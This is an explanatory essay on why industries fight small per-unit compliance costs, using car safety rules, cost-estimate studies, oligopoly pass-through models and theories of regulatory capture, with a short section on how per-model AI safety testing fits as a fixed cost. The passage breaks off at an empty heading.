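# Why Industries Resist Small Per-Unit Compliance Costs, and What This Means for AI Safety Testing

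## What a per-unit compliance cost is, and why resistance to it is puzzling

A compliance cost is everything a firm spends or forgoes to meet a rule. The per-unit cost is the part that rises with each product the firm makes or sells, as when a government requires a safety device on every car or heater. It often comes to a few dollars on a product that sells for thousands, and every seller in the market has to pay it. Industries fight such rules anyway, sometimes in court. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) announced a lawsuit by the US carmakers' trade group against a braking rule the group considered infeasible.

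A dispute over keyless cars involved even less money. The driver of a car with a push-button start can walk away with the key in a pocket and the engine still running. If the car is in a garage, carbon monoxide can fill the house. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed an alarm for drivers who leave the engine on and a standard way of switching the engine off. Most cars would have needed only new software and a change to sounds they could already make. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011) estimated the total cost at less than $500,000 a year for the entire industry. The New York Times' *Deadly Convenience* (2018) reported that carmakers opposed the plan and the agency let it languish.

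Half a million dollars a year is almost nothing to the car industry, and the companies do not seem to have objected to that cost. According to Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Has the Most Keyless Ignition Related Deaths, But Takes no Action*, the companies feared that louder warnings would annoy their customers, and they criticized the agency for relying on consumer complaints as evidence. So the price of a device may not explain why an industry resists it. Separating the kinds of cost that a rule creates helps show when it does.

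### Four kinds of cost

Suppose a portable electric heater sells for $100 and earns its maker $10 in profit. A new rule requires a switch that cuts the power when the heater tips over. The switch costs $1 per heater. Laboratory fees and record-keeping cost the firm another $100,000 a year. Before it can sell any heater with the switch, the firm must also redesign the casing and retool the factory, at a one-time cost of $500,000. This work delays the new model's launch by three months.

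| Cost of the rule | Selling 100,000 heaters a year | Selling 200,000 heaters a year |
|---|---|---|
| Per-unit cost (the switch) | $100,000 a year, or $1 a heater | $200,000 a year, or $1 a heater |
| Fixed compliance cost (laboratory and records) | $100,000 a year, or $1 a heater | $100,000 a year, or 50 cents a heater |
| One-time redesign, over five years of sales | $500,000, or $1 a heater | $500,000, or 50 cents a heater |
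| Delay cost (three months), over five years of sales | $250,000, or 50 cents a heater | $500,000, or 50 cents a heater |

The switch is the simplest case. OECD guidance (2014) classes such spending as a materials cost and gives the example of a builder who must fit double-glazed windows instead of single-glazed ones. The builder pays the extra cost on every house.

A fixed compliance cost stays the same however many units the firm sells, so the cost per unit falls as sales grow. The redesign is also a fixed cost, but the firm pays for it before earning anything from the new heater and cannot get the money back by making fewer of them. Official estimates tend to hide this. PM&C's *Regulatory Burden Measurement Framework* (2026), the Australian government's manual for costing new rules, tells officials to divide a start-up cost by the life of the policy, normally ten years. The heater firm's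 $500,000 would appear as $50,000 a year. That makes policies easier to compare, but the firm still has to pay the whole sum at the start.

Delay cost is the profit a firm loses because a rule makes it release a product later. Like the cost of the switches, it grows with sales. A three-month delay loses the smaller firm 25,000 heater sales and the larger firm 50,000, or fewer if some customers wait for the new heater. PM&C uses a narrower definition, which counts a delay only while an application or approval keeps a business from trading. In its example, approval takes six months but the firm would not have been ready to trade until the fourth month, so only two months of lost sales count. Three months of retooling at the heater factory would not count under this definition.

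Dividing the total compliance cost by the number of heaters gives $3.50 per heater for the smaller firm and $2.50 for the larger. Only $1 of either figure is a per-unit cost in the strict sense. When a regulator or trade group quotes a cost "per vehicle" or "per product", it may well be quoting this kind of average, which changes with sales.

### Small compared with what?

Suppose now that a rule adds a $20 part to every new car in a market of 15 million cars a year. That is close to the size of the US market, where WardsAuto reports sales of 15 to 16 million. The industry's bill is $300 million a year. Suppose also that the typical car sells for $30,000 and leaves its maker a profit margin of $1,500. (These are round numbers for easy arithmetic. The average new vehicle in the United States sold for $49,855 in July 2026, according to Kelley Blue Book's *New-Vehicle Prices Trend Higher in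 July as Incentives Decline* (2026).)

A $20 cost is less than a tenth of one percent of the car's price, so a buyer would hardly notice it. But it is 1.3% of the margin, a share twenty times as large. A company that sells two million of these cars a year and cannot raise its price loses $40 million of its $3 billion total margin. An executive would notice that loss, though it would not threaten the company.

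A third way to state the cost is as an industry total. The OECD guidance described a long-standing American practice of requiring a full analysis of benefits and costs only for rules that would cost more than $100 million a year. A rule requiring a $20 part would cost the industry three times that much, and so count as a major regulation. The total also depends heavily on how many products or firms the rule covers, and the OECD warned that officials are often more likely to make large errors in counting the affected firms than in estimating what each will pay. Keyless ignition shows how much the count matters. If the industry had spent the full $500,000, the cost would have been about 40 cents for each of the 1.2 million keyless vehicles produced for the 2008 model year, but less than 4 cents for each of the 13.2 million vehicles of all kinds sold in 2008.

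Regulators have to choose what to compare a cost with too, and the choice can decide whether the cost counts as significant. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, uses thresholds of 1% of a firm's annual revenue or 5% of its annual profit. American Action Forum's *Regulation Review* looked at one OSHA rule that affected more than 650,000 organizations, nearly all of them small. Among the small organizations, costs exceeded the revenue threshold in one industry and the profit threshold in fifteen. The hypothetical car part would reach neither threshold, since it would have to cost $75 to reach 5% of the margin and $300 to reach 1% of the price.

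The last denominator is the harm the rule prevents. If the $20 part saved 300 lives a year, each life saved would cost $1 million; if it saved three, each would cost $100 million, though the part would be 0.07% of the price of the car in both cases. NHTSA could not quantify the benefits of its keyless alarm, so it calculated that the alarm would have to prevent one serious injury every three years to justify its cost. At the agency's upper limit for that cost, this means paying $1.5 million to avoid one serious injury.

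CPSC's *Somebody Always Pays* (2015), an opinion piece on the website of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, disputes that a safety rule must add any cost to society. Commission staff estimated that incidents involving consumer products kill about 37,000 people a year in the United States and injure 38 million, at a cost of at least $1 trillion. Victims, insurers and taxpayers already bear that cost, and on this view a good rule mostly moves it to the people who make and use the product. The argument holds only to the extent that the safety device works, since a device that prevents nothing only adds expense. Even when it works, the manufacturer gets little of the saving unless injured customers would otherwise have sued or other customers would have stayed away. A cost that is tiny compared with the harm can therefore still be a loss to the firm that pays it.

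### Who has to pay

We have assumed so far that every firm faces the same rule, but this is rare in practice. An incumbent is a firm already selling in the market when a rule is proposed, and an entrant is one that starts selling later. Covered firms must obey the rule, while exempt firms are rivals that don't have to because of their size, location, start date or type of product.

The Competition and Markets Authority's *Competition assessment guidelines* (2023), a British manual for officials, describes a hypothetical rule requiring hair salons in England to send their towels to a professional laundry. The rule would not apply to salons in Scotland and Wales, or to hairdressers who work in their customers' homes. If English salons raised their prices to pay for the laundry, some of their customers would switch to these competitors.

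Competitive asymmetry is a difference in cost or speed between rivals that a rule creates or widens. It can come from an exemption, but it can also arise when every firm follows the same rule. If the two sales levels in the table belonged to competing firms, both would buy the same switch, but the smaller firm would pay $1 more per heater to comply, a tenth of its profit. The Competition and Markets Authority similarly says that high fixed costs are more likely to keep new firms out than costs that vary with the scale of production. It adds that existing suppliers can often persuade policymakers to exempt them from a new rule, at least for a time, so newcomers face a cost that established firms do not.

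### The argument for indifference

Many people's first reaction is that the firms are being unreasonable. *We meet all Federal regulations*, a post on Seth's Blog, asks why anyone would lobby against a fix for keyless cars that it says, without a source, would cost a dollar per car. It argues that rules like this do not reduce the industry's sales and that they raise standards equally for all competitors. Yet restaurants fought smoking bans, and makers of baseball bats fought a ban on aluminum bats for children.

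Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The cost is small, both for the buyer and beside the firm's profits.
2. The cost falls on all competing sellers about equally, so no firm gains or loses ground to another.
3. Buyers will pay it. Firms raise their prices to match the cost, and sales hardly fall.

If all three are true, a firm that cares only about profit earns about as much profit as before and has no reason to spend money on lawyers.

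The premises partly depend on one another. The third concerns pass-through, the share of a cost increase that reaches buyers as a higher price. Pass-through depends partly on whether the whole industry bears the cost or only some firms do. A covered firm that raises its price by $20 may lose the sale to an exempt rival that doesn't. So if the second premise fails, the third may fail too. The first premise matters most when the third fails, because the firm then pays the $20 out of its margin. Researchers can test the premises by comparing forecasts of a rule's cost with what firms actually spent, looking for rivals outside the rule, and tracking prices.

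There is also an assumption that the list leaves out, namely that the compliance cost is the only thing the rule does to the firm. The official figures do not settle this, because they omit a good deal by design. PM&C's method leaves out fines, legal fees, effects on competition, and the value of opportunities a firm gives up for any reason other than delay. An estimate of $20 a car could be exactly right and still miss what worries the company's lawyers. It would also miss the annoyed customers of the keyless-car dispute. (Firms can be wrong about their own interests as well, and fight a rule that would have done them no harm.)

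### When the unit is an AI model

Rules that require safety testing of artificial intelligence fit this scheme awkwardly. Per-model testing requires a developer to assess each new AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before release. The unit is the model, and a developer may release only a few a year. Unlike a carmaker, which installs a part in every car, the developer does not repeat the tests for each copy of the model or each customer, however many there are.

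Testing is therefore much more like the heater's laboratory fee than its switch. PM&C's manual, which does not discuss AI, treats testing similarly. It lists the cost of conducting tests among administrative costs, and its formula for labour multiplies the time a task takes by the wage, the number of times staff perform it, and the number of staff and businesses involved. The formula does not include sales. A developer's testing bill roughly doubles if it releases twice as many models, but stays the same if it has twice as many customers. If the developer has to hold back a release until the results are in, it also bears a delay cost, which does grow with the business the model would have won.

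This changes how the argument for indifference applies. Two developers could face the same law and the same testing bill, but if one had a thousand times as many customers, its cost per customer would be a thousandth as large. The second premise would then fail even if the law exempted no one. The first would depend on what the model earns, since there is no sticker price to compare with the bill. The bill would also depend heavily on how the law defines a new model, a kind of question carmakers rarely face because cars are easy to count. A developer that updates its system every month might owe one round of tests a year or twelve, depending on which updates meet the definition.

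## How small the cost really is: disputed estimates before and after a rule

The argument for indifference assumes that the cost is small, but nobody knows what a rule will cost before it takes effect. Regulators' and firms' forecasts can be very far apart. When the US government decided to require better automatic brakes on new cars, the carmakers' highest estimate of the cost per car was more than 180 times the regulator's average.

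### The braking standard

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or both to detect that a car is about to hit something, and brakes if the driver has not. In 2016, twenty manufacturers with more than 99% of the US market promised to fit a low-speed version to nearly all their new vehicles. By 2022, about 90% of new vehicles had one.

These systems only had to slow the car in certain low-speed tests, but the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen in faster crashes. Congress ordered a performance standard in 2021, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* set one in spring 2024. On a test track, a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 50 mph if the driver does nothing, and at up to 62 mph if the driver brakes too gently. It must also avoid pedestrian mannequins in daylight and in the dark. Outside these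 tests, the system must work at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. NHTSA gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply and small ones an extra year. It estimated that the standard would prevent 362 deaths and prevent or lessen about 24,000 injuries over the lifetime of each year's new vehicles.

### From $23 to $4,200 a car

NHTSA first assumed that carmakers could meet the standard with new software alone. After some of them objected, it assumed that 5% of new vehicles would also need a radar as a second sensor. It estimated that the software would cost $282 million a year and the radar $72 million, a total of $354 million in 2020 dollars. GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024), a review by the audit office of Congress, gives NHTSA's estimate as about $23 per light vehicle.

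The $23 per car in this estimate is an average. The figures imply about 15.4 million vehicles a year, which works out at $18 per vehicle for software and about $93 for each radar. Nineteen cars in twenty would need only the software, at $18, while the twentieth would also need a radar, bringing its cost to about $111. The estimate also starts from a car that already has some form of automatic braking, and it leaves out the more than $1 billion that, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry had already spent developing the technology.

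In June 2024 the Alliance asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard. In a survey, its members had estimated that making current systems compliant would cost between $200 and $4,200 per vehicle. NHTSA (2024) replied that the carmakers had included the cost of lidar, a sensor that uses lasers, and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view. The standard requires neither, and the agency said the two accounted for a large part of the $4,200 estimate.

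That explains the high end of the range, $4,200, better than the low end, $200, which is still almost nine times the agency's average. But the survey also has a serious weakness, because it doesn't show how many cars lie near each end. The industry's bill would be about $3 billion a year if the cost were $200 for nearly every car, and about $65 billion if it were $4,200.

The 5% assumption was also in dispute. NHTSA had based it on its own test data, reports from carmakers and a discussion with Bosch, a large supplier of braking systems. The Alliance said the agency had misrepresented that discussion, and Bosch sent a letter to clarify what it had meant. NHTSA then relied on a second calculation, which assumed that half of all new vehicles needed a radar. It said the benefits of the standard would greatly exceed its costs even under that assumption. The table compares the estimates, with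 NHTSA's totals divided by 15.4 million vehicles.

| Estimate | Cost per vehicle | Cost to the industry per year |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, radar on 5% of vehicles | $23 | $354 million |
| NHTSA, radar on 50% of vehicles | about $65 | about $1 billion |
| Lowest figure in the Alliance's survey, as NHTSA reported it, if it held for every vehicle | $200 | about $3 billion |
| Point at which costs equal NHTSA's estimate of the benefits | about $400 to $495 | $6.2 to $7.6 billion |
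| Highest figure in the Alliance's survey, as NHTSA reported it, if it held for every vehicle | $4,200 | about $65 billion |

The standard would be worth its cost at either $23 or $200, so the difference hardly matters to NHTSA, but it matters a good deal to a carmaker. On the hypothetical car with a $1,500 margin, $23 is 1.5% of the margin, $65 is about 4% and $200 is 13%.

### Why the estimates differ

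NHTSA wanted to defend its standard and the Alliance wanted to change it, so each had a reason to prefer the figure it gave. But each could also have believed its figure, because they were estimating different things.

NHTSA looked for the cheapest way to comply and concluded that carmakers could do it mostly by tuning and calibrating the systems they already had. Volkswagen disagreed, arguing that existing vacuum brakes could not reasonably meet the requirements and that the tests in the dark might require infrared cameras. NHTSA answered that current cars had strong enough brakes. Carmakers could choose to install better ones, but the agency did not count that as a cost of the rule.

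NHTSA's method leaves out what carmakers spend on equipment as a precaution. A carmaker has to choose its equipment years before the car goes on sale, when it may not yet know whether the cheapest design will pass. If the software is inadequate, the company cannot legally sell the car. An engineer might reasonably pay for another sensor to avoid that risk, even if the sensor later proves unnecessary.

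The two sides were also thinking about different cars. In NHTSA's tests, one vehicle that cost less than the average new car was able to meet the requirements, although the Alliance pointed out that it did not avoid contact on every run of the hardest test. This result is good evidence that compliance does not require expensive technology, but weaker evidence about the rest of the market. One commenter described the difficulties of low-slung cars made in small numbers, whose radar would have to sit very close to the ground and would be exposed to more interference. An average cost per vehicle doesn't show how much more the companies that make these cars might have to spend. Software adds to the difference between companies because developing it is mostly a fixed cost, so a figure of $18 per vehicle is easier to believe for a company that sells two million cars a year than for one that sells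 two thousand.

Carmakers also have to allow a margin for error. They asked NHTSA to let a car pass if it avoided a collision in, say, five runs out of seven. The agency refused, so a car that usually stops in time still fails. The Alliance noted that in tests of three vehicles at low speeds, the moment of braking had varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 62 mph a car travels about four metres in that time. If the variation is as large at high speed, engineers have to aim to stop several metres early to be confident of passing. NHTSA replied that every safety standard involves some variation between vehicles and that controlling it is the manufacturer's job. That is fair, but controlling it still takes engineering time and testing. Braking earlier also makes the car more likely to brake unnecessarily, which annoys customers and could cause a rear-end crash.

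The carmakers were plainly right about one of the tests, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The Alliance calculated that a narrow car would normally have about 0.35 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking, but only 0.15 seconds if every permitted deviation in the test set-up shortened that time. NHTSA checked the calculation, agreed that the test was harder than it had intended, and changed the test.

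The deadline also affects the cost. NHTSA originally proposed giving carmakers three years to meet most of the requirements and four to meet the rest. It extended the deadline to five years because redesigning cars outside their normal development cycle would have made the standard significantly more expensive. Several carmakers had asked for at least seven years. The same standard can cost much more for a model that has just been redesigned than for one that is already due for a redesign.

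### The lawsuit and the delay

NHTSA made some technical corrections in November 2024 but refused to relax the no-contact requirement. The Alliance sued on January 17, 2025. It said it supported automatic braking and objected only to a standard it considered infeasible. It preferred the European approach, which allows the brakes to reduce the force of a collision instead of always preventing it. Its president, John Bozzella, also complained that the rule would make vehicles more expensive and endlessly frustrate drivers. According to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the standard.

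On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cited preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles, which showed that current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. The announcement did not include the share of vehicles that passed.

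The tests may not have been decisive. The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* reported in September 2025 that the agency was already planning to give carmakers another two years. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary, since the original deadline had allowed more than five years and 90% of new cars already had some form of automatic braking. The 90% figure is weak support, because it includes systems that could not pass the new tests. In 2024 NHTSA said that most vehicles on sale did not meet all the requirements. Tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, are better evidence for the advocates' view. In its 43 mph test, which is slower than the hardest test in the standard, the share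 of vehicles that avoided a stationary car on every run rose from 10% to 56% in just one year, between the 2023 and 2024 models.

In its formal notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency gave a further reason for the delay. It worried that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles, and so be unable to sell them. Bozzella similarly warned that carmakers might withdraw some models unless the standard changed substantially, as Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reported.

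If a car model can't pass, the rule costs the carmaker its whole profit on that model rather than the price of the sensors. Suppose the carmaker sees a 2% chance of this for a model that earns $1,500 in profit per car. The expected loss is $30 per car, more than NHTSA's figure of $23 for the equipment. Even a small risk of failure can therefore outweigh the cost of the parts, though trade groups have an obvious reason to exaggerate such risks.

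### Forecasts and later costs

Nobody can yet say whose cost estimate for the brakes was right, because the standard has not taken effect. Researchers have checked the forecasts for some older rules.

The best-known comparison is *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000) by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, of the research institute Resources for the Future. They collected 28 rules, most of them from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and OSHA, that had cost estimates from both before and after the rule. They counted a forecast as accurate if it was within about 25% of the later figure. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

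This result, which people often cite as proof that rules turn out cheaper than expected, is much less clear for unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution. Unit-cost forecasts for EPA and OSHA rules were often accurate, and the inaccurate ones were too low about as often as too high. The main exception was rules that used economic incentives, such as pollution permits that firms could trade. Regulators consistently overestimated the unit costs of those rules.

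A regulator can be about right on the unit cost and still be far off on the total. Suppose it expects 1,000 factories to install a $1 million filter, or $1 billion in total. Only 600 do, because some already have one and others ignore the rule. The total is 40% lower than expected, but each factory that bought a filter still paid $1 million. The rule also removes less pollution than the regulator promised. Harrington and his colleagues found that mistakes of this kind, about what firms were already doing and how many would comply, explained most of the gap in accuracy between total and unit cost estimates.

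For a firm that has to buy the filter, only the unit cost matters, and the study gives it little reason to expect that cost to be lower than estimated. The exception is more encouraging, because firms that could choose how to cut pollution often found cheaper ways than the regulator had foreseen. The braking standard gives carmakers some of the same freedom, since it sets a result and lets their engineers choose the equipment.

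Most of these forecasts came from regulators, so they are weak evidence of whether industries exaggerate. In *Comparison of EPA and Other Estimates of Mobile Source Rule Costs to Actual Price Changes* (2002), John Anderson and Todd Sherwood of the EPA compared the agency's and the industry's forecasts for vehicle and fuel rules with what happened to prices. The EPA's forecasts tended to be too high, and the industry's tended to be higher still. Prices are an imperfect measure of cost, however, since carmakers may not pass on the whole cost.

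The EPA's *Retrospective Study of the Costs of EPA Regulations* (2014) examined a handful of the agency's rules in detail, including limits on arsenic in drinking water and on locomotive exhaust. Several cases suggested that the cost estimates made before the rules took effect were too high, but the agency's economists did not consider the evidence conclusive. Firms rarely publish what they spend on compliance, and it is hard to separate that spending from investments they would have made anyway.

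Together, these studies are a reason to doubt the top of an industry's range of cost estimates, but not a good reason to assume that the cost per unit will fall below the regulator's estimate.

### Air bags and catalytic converters

Air bags fit this pattern fairly well. In 1984 the US Department of Transportation estimated that front air bags for the driver and passenger would cost $320 per car, while large American carmakers put the cost at around $800. By the mid-1990s, as air bags were becoming standard, they cost a few hundred dollars per car, much closer to the government's forecast. Volume was important because an air bag that a supplier makes for a few luxury models costs far more than one it makes by the million, and a rule that covers every car creates the larger market.

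The catalytic converter, which cleans a car's exhaust, is a better-known and more complicated example. A 1970 law required carmakers to cut some emissions by 90% by 1975. In 1972 a General Motors vice president, Ernest Starkman, warned that having to put converters on all its 1975 models could stop all of the company's production. Most 1975 cars had converters, and production continued. GM's fuel economy even improved, because with converters cleaning the exhaust, engineers could again tune the engines for efficiency.

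But the 1975 cars did not have to meet the standard Starkman was talking about, because the EPA had postponed it in 1973 and set a looser interim one. We can't tell from this what meeting the original deadline would have cost. The price of the converter also leaves out the cost to oil refiners and filling stations, which had to supply unleaded fuel because leaded gasoline ruins converters.

### What the comparisons miss

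Twenty-eight rules is a tiny share of those that US agencies have issued, and the sample isn't random, because researchers could only use rules whose costs someone had gone back to measure. Some of the most expensive proposals never reach that point, because the regulator weakens or withdraws them once the problems become clear. If NHTSA eventually relaxes its braking tests, nobody will observe the cost of the original version. Leaving out such cases makes forecasts look too high. But a regulator is also more likely to adopt a rule if it has underestimated the cost, which biases the sample in the other direction. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

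A firm can also comply cheaply by making its product worse, and its accounts will not show the loss as a compliance cost. In the early 1970s, carmakers reduced emissions partly by adjusting engines in ways that made cars hesitate, stall and burn more fuel. *The Nonpecuniary Costs of Automobile Emissions Standards* (Bresnahan and Yao, 1985) used second-hand car prices to estimate how much drivers disliked the change. The losses were substantial at first and shrank as the technology improved. Brakes that engage without cause would impose a similar loss on drivers, which NHTSA's $23 estimate does not include.

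The remaining objection is that small costs add up. NHTSA has estimated the combined cost per car of all its safety standards, partly by having engineers take the equipment apart to work out what it costs to make. The total for the average 2019 passenger car was $2,428, or about 9.2% of the car's cost. An earlier estimate for the average 2012 car was $1,929 in 2012 dollars, or about 7.6%. Both totals include equipment that carmakers installed before any rule required it, so the standards did not cause all of this spending.

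The braking standard would add only about 1% to the 2019 total. A regulator who considers it alone will see a trivial cost, and could say the same of each later rule. The benefits add up too, and if each rule is worth its cost, the whole set probably is as well. But this does not help a carmaker whose customers have limited budgets. Some of them will respond to a higher price by keeping their old cars, which lack the new brakes, for longer.

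## Why a small cost shared by all can be worth fighting

Firms often can't raise their prices by the full amount of a shared cost, and when they do raise prices, the industry usually loses some sales. This weakens the third premise of the argument for indifference, that buyers will pay.

### How much of the cost buyers pay

If a $20 part raises the price of a car by $15, pass-through is 75%. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) works out what determines this share. The paper discusses taxes, but a $20 part affects a carmaker's pricing in the same way as a $20 tax per car. The split also doesn't depend on who formally pays. If the law made drivers buy the part themselves, carmakers would have to cut their prices by $5, and drivers would still pay $15 more in total.

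In a perfectly competitive market, where no firm is large enough to influence the price, the formula is:

pass-through = 1 / (1 + elasticity of demand / elasticity of supply)

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which production rises. If the two are equal, buyers and sellers split a per-unit compliance cost evenly. If buyers are half as responsive as sellers, buyers pay two-thirds of it.

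Given enough time, a perfectly competitive industry passes the whole cost on to customers. Its firms earn only a normal return on their investment in the long run, as LibreTexts' *Effect of Taxes* explains, so they have no extra profit to absorb the cost. The third premise holds best here, but prices rise by the full amount only after some firms have shrunk or closed, and a company that has just built a factory may lose money for years in the meantime.

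By contrast, a monopolist's profit falls by almost the entire compliance bill, even if it can pass half of a small cost on to its customers. Before the rule, it had already set the price that earned it the most money, so charging slightly more would have lost it enough sales to cancel out the gain. Raising the price after the rule wins back very little for the same reason.

### A market in which every firm pays

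Most of the industries discussed here lie between these extremes, with a limited number of large firms. In a simple model of such a market, *n* identical firms each choose how much to sell. The price is *a* minus the total quantity sold, so *a* is the price at which nobody buys. Each unit costs *c* to make, and the rule adds *t* to that cost for every firm.

A firm that sells q units earns a margin of (price − c − t) on each. If it sells one more, it earns that margin again, but it also pushes the price down by $1 on the q units it was already selling. So it expands until the margin equals q. Total sales are nq, which makes the margin a − nq − c − t, and setting this equal to q gives:

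- sales per firm: (a − c − t)/(n + 1)
- profit per firm: the square of that amount
- increase in price: nt/(n + 1)

Suppose there are two firms, a − c is $100 and the rule costs $2 per unit. Each firm's sales fall from 33.3 units to 32.7, and its profit falls from $1,111 to $1,067, or about 4%. The price rises by $1.33, so buyers pay two-thirds of the cost. But the firms' combined profit also falls by about two-thirds of the cost. Half of that loss is the 67 cents per unit that they fail to pass on, and the other half is profit on sales lost to the higher price.

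The table shows the same $2 cost with different numbers of firms.

| Number of firms | Pass-through | Lost profit as a share of the compliance bill | Cost as a share of the original margin | Fall in each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | about 100% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 67% | about 67% | 6% | 4% |
| 10 | 91% | about 18% | 22% | 4% |

The last column never changes because two effects cancel out in this model: more competition lets firms pass on more of the cost, but it also leaves them with thinner margins. The percentage cut in profits depends on the size of t compared with a − c, the gap between the most that any buyer would pay and the cost of production. If that gap were $50 instead of $100, the same $2 would cut profits by about 8%, however many firms there were.

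The model assumes that every seller pays the cost. If a rival were exempt, the price would rise less and the sellers who pay would lose more. The results apply only to per-unit costs. A fixed cost, such as the heater maker's laboratory fee, does not change how many units it is most profitable to sell, so the price stays the same and the firms bear the whole fee, unless some of them leave the market.

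The hypothetical $20 car part would cost the industry $300 million a year. If there were nine equal carmakers, they would raise the price of a car by $18 and lose about a fifth of the bill in profit, or $60 million a year. That is only about 0.3% of their combined margin, so the argument for indifference is nearly right about how little the rule would hurt them, but $60 million can pay for a lot of lobbying.

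### When a higher cost raises profits

These results also depend on the model's assumption that demand is a straight line. With other shapes, a cost increase can raise firms' profits. Seade (1983), in *Prices, Profits and Taxes in Oligopoly*, showed that this happens to identical firms with constant unit costs when a measure of the curvature of demand is greater than 2. If the elasticity of demand is the same at every price, this condition holds when the elasticity is below 1.

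Suppose three firms face a demand elasticity of 0.5 and their unit cost rises by 2%. In the model, they raise the price by 2% and lose 1% of their sales, so their revenue rises by about 1%. Profit is a constant share of revenue in this case, so it also rises by about 1%. All three firms wanted the industry to sell less at a higher price, but none would cut its sales alone. The extra cost makes them all cut back at once.

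Seade illustrated this, but did not test it, with the large oil companies, whose profits jumped along with the price of their crude oil after 1973. Motorists could do little about it at first, but their demand became more elastic over the following years, and the companies' profits fell back. According to *Effects of Cost Changes on Oligopolists' Profits*, when firms differ in size, the same cost increase can help some of them and harm others, depending on their market shares.

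A low elasticity of demand seems less plausible for cars or off-road vehicles than for petrol, since people can put off buying a new vehicle more easily than they can stop driving to work. An industry that expected to profit from a rule would have little reason to fight it, so firms that oppose one probably expect to lose something, though not necessarily the cost of the part.

### Why firms organise more easily than the public

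The $60 million loss explains why carmakers would dislike the rule, but not why they would act together. Defeating it would help all of them, even those that spent nothing on the campaign, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large stakes overcome this problem more easily than large groups do. Each of the nine carmakers would save almost $7 million a year, so any one of them could sensibly pay alone for a $2 million campaign that was likely to succeed.

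Nobody on the other side has a stake like that. If the part saved 300 lives a year, the people saved would have no way of knowing it. Each of the 15 million buyers would pay $18 more for a slightly safer car, which gives them little reason to write to a legislator for or against the rule. Large groups can still organise if they offer something that only contributors receive, which Olson called a selective incentive. A trade association can do this too, for instance by giving members market data or a seat on a technical committee.

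The economist George Stigler applied this kind of reasoning to regulation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Governments can force people to do things, and industries want them to use that power against competitors. Politicians need votes and money, which an organised industry can supply, while most voters have little reason to learn about the policy. Stigler concluded that industries generally obtain the regulation that governs them and that it mainly serves their interests.

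The evidence for this was thin. Stigler found, for instance, that states set stricter truck weight limits where railroads carried freight over short distances, and so competed with trucks most directly. Carrigan and Coglianese suggest another explanation in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Railroad journeys may be shorter in densely populated states, where heavy trucks also endanger more people. The limits might then have protected the public as well as the railroads.

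Stigler's theory does not easily explain safety rules that an industry fights, since the industry did not ask for them. Sam Peltzman's 1976 version explains them better. In it, a regulator wants political support from both consumers and firms, so it gives neither side everything. A firm can then gain from lobbying even when it has no hope of stopping a rule, because it may get a weaker standard or a later deadline. The extra two years that NHTSA proposed for the braking standard would be such a compromise, although the agency gave technical reasons for it. Peltzman still considers Stigler's main ideas important but now reads them less absolutely, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

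Legislatures sometimes pass costly safety laws despite the advantage of concentrated interests. *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), by the political scientist James Q. Wilson, sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or many. When a few firms would pay and the benefits would be spread across the public, Wilson expected a law to pass only if a skilled advocate took up the cause, often after a scandal. He called this entrepreneurial politics. Cheit's *Setting Safety Standards* (1990) describes how Wilson used it to explain the creation of OSHA, the CPSC and the EPA, at a time of hostility to business and widely reported horror stories.

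A catastrophe holds the public's attention only for a while, as Cheit notes, but the firms stay interested. We should therefore expect an industry to have more influence once news coverage has faded and an agency is working out the details of the tests.

### What a fight costs

Lobbying against a safety rule can be very cheap. *Industries turn to Bracewell lobbyists to scuttle product safety rules* (Levin, 2019) reported what four American industries paid a single law and lobbying firm over several years. Makers of off-road vehicles paid more than $3.7 million, makers of window blinds $1.9 million, the trade group for table-saw makers over $1.46 million, and makers of portable generators $610,000. All four had held off a mandatory CPSC standard.

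The off-road vehicle makers came closest to losing. By 2015 their vehicles had been involved in more than 460 deaths, and the commission was nearing a final vote on a rule to make them less likely to roll over. The industry turned to Congress, where two senators sponsored a bill to stop the commission from acting until the National Academy of Sciences had studied the engineering. The study would have cost up to $1 million, and the bill provided no money for it. The commission's engineers negotiated improvements to the industry's voluntary standard instead.

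If the $20 car part would cost carmakers $60 million a year in profit, a $3.7 million campaign would pay for itself by delaying the rule for just over three weeks. If carmakers likewise bore a fifth of the $354 million a year that NHTSA estimated for the braking standard, a two-year delay would save them about $140 million. Levin's figures leave out the industries' own staff and any other lobbyists they hired, so the full cost of a campaign is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to make these delays unprofitable.

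### Who a trade association speaks for

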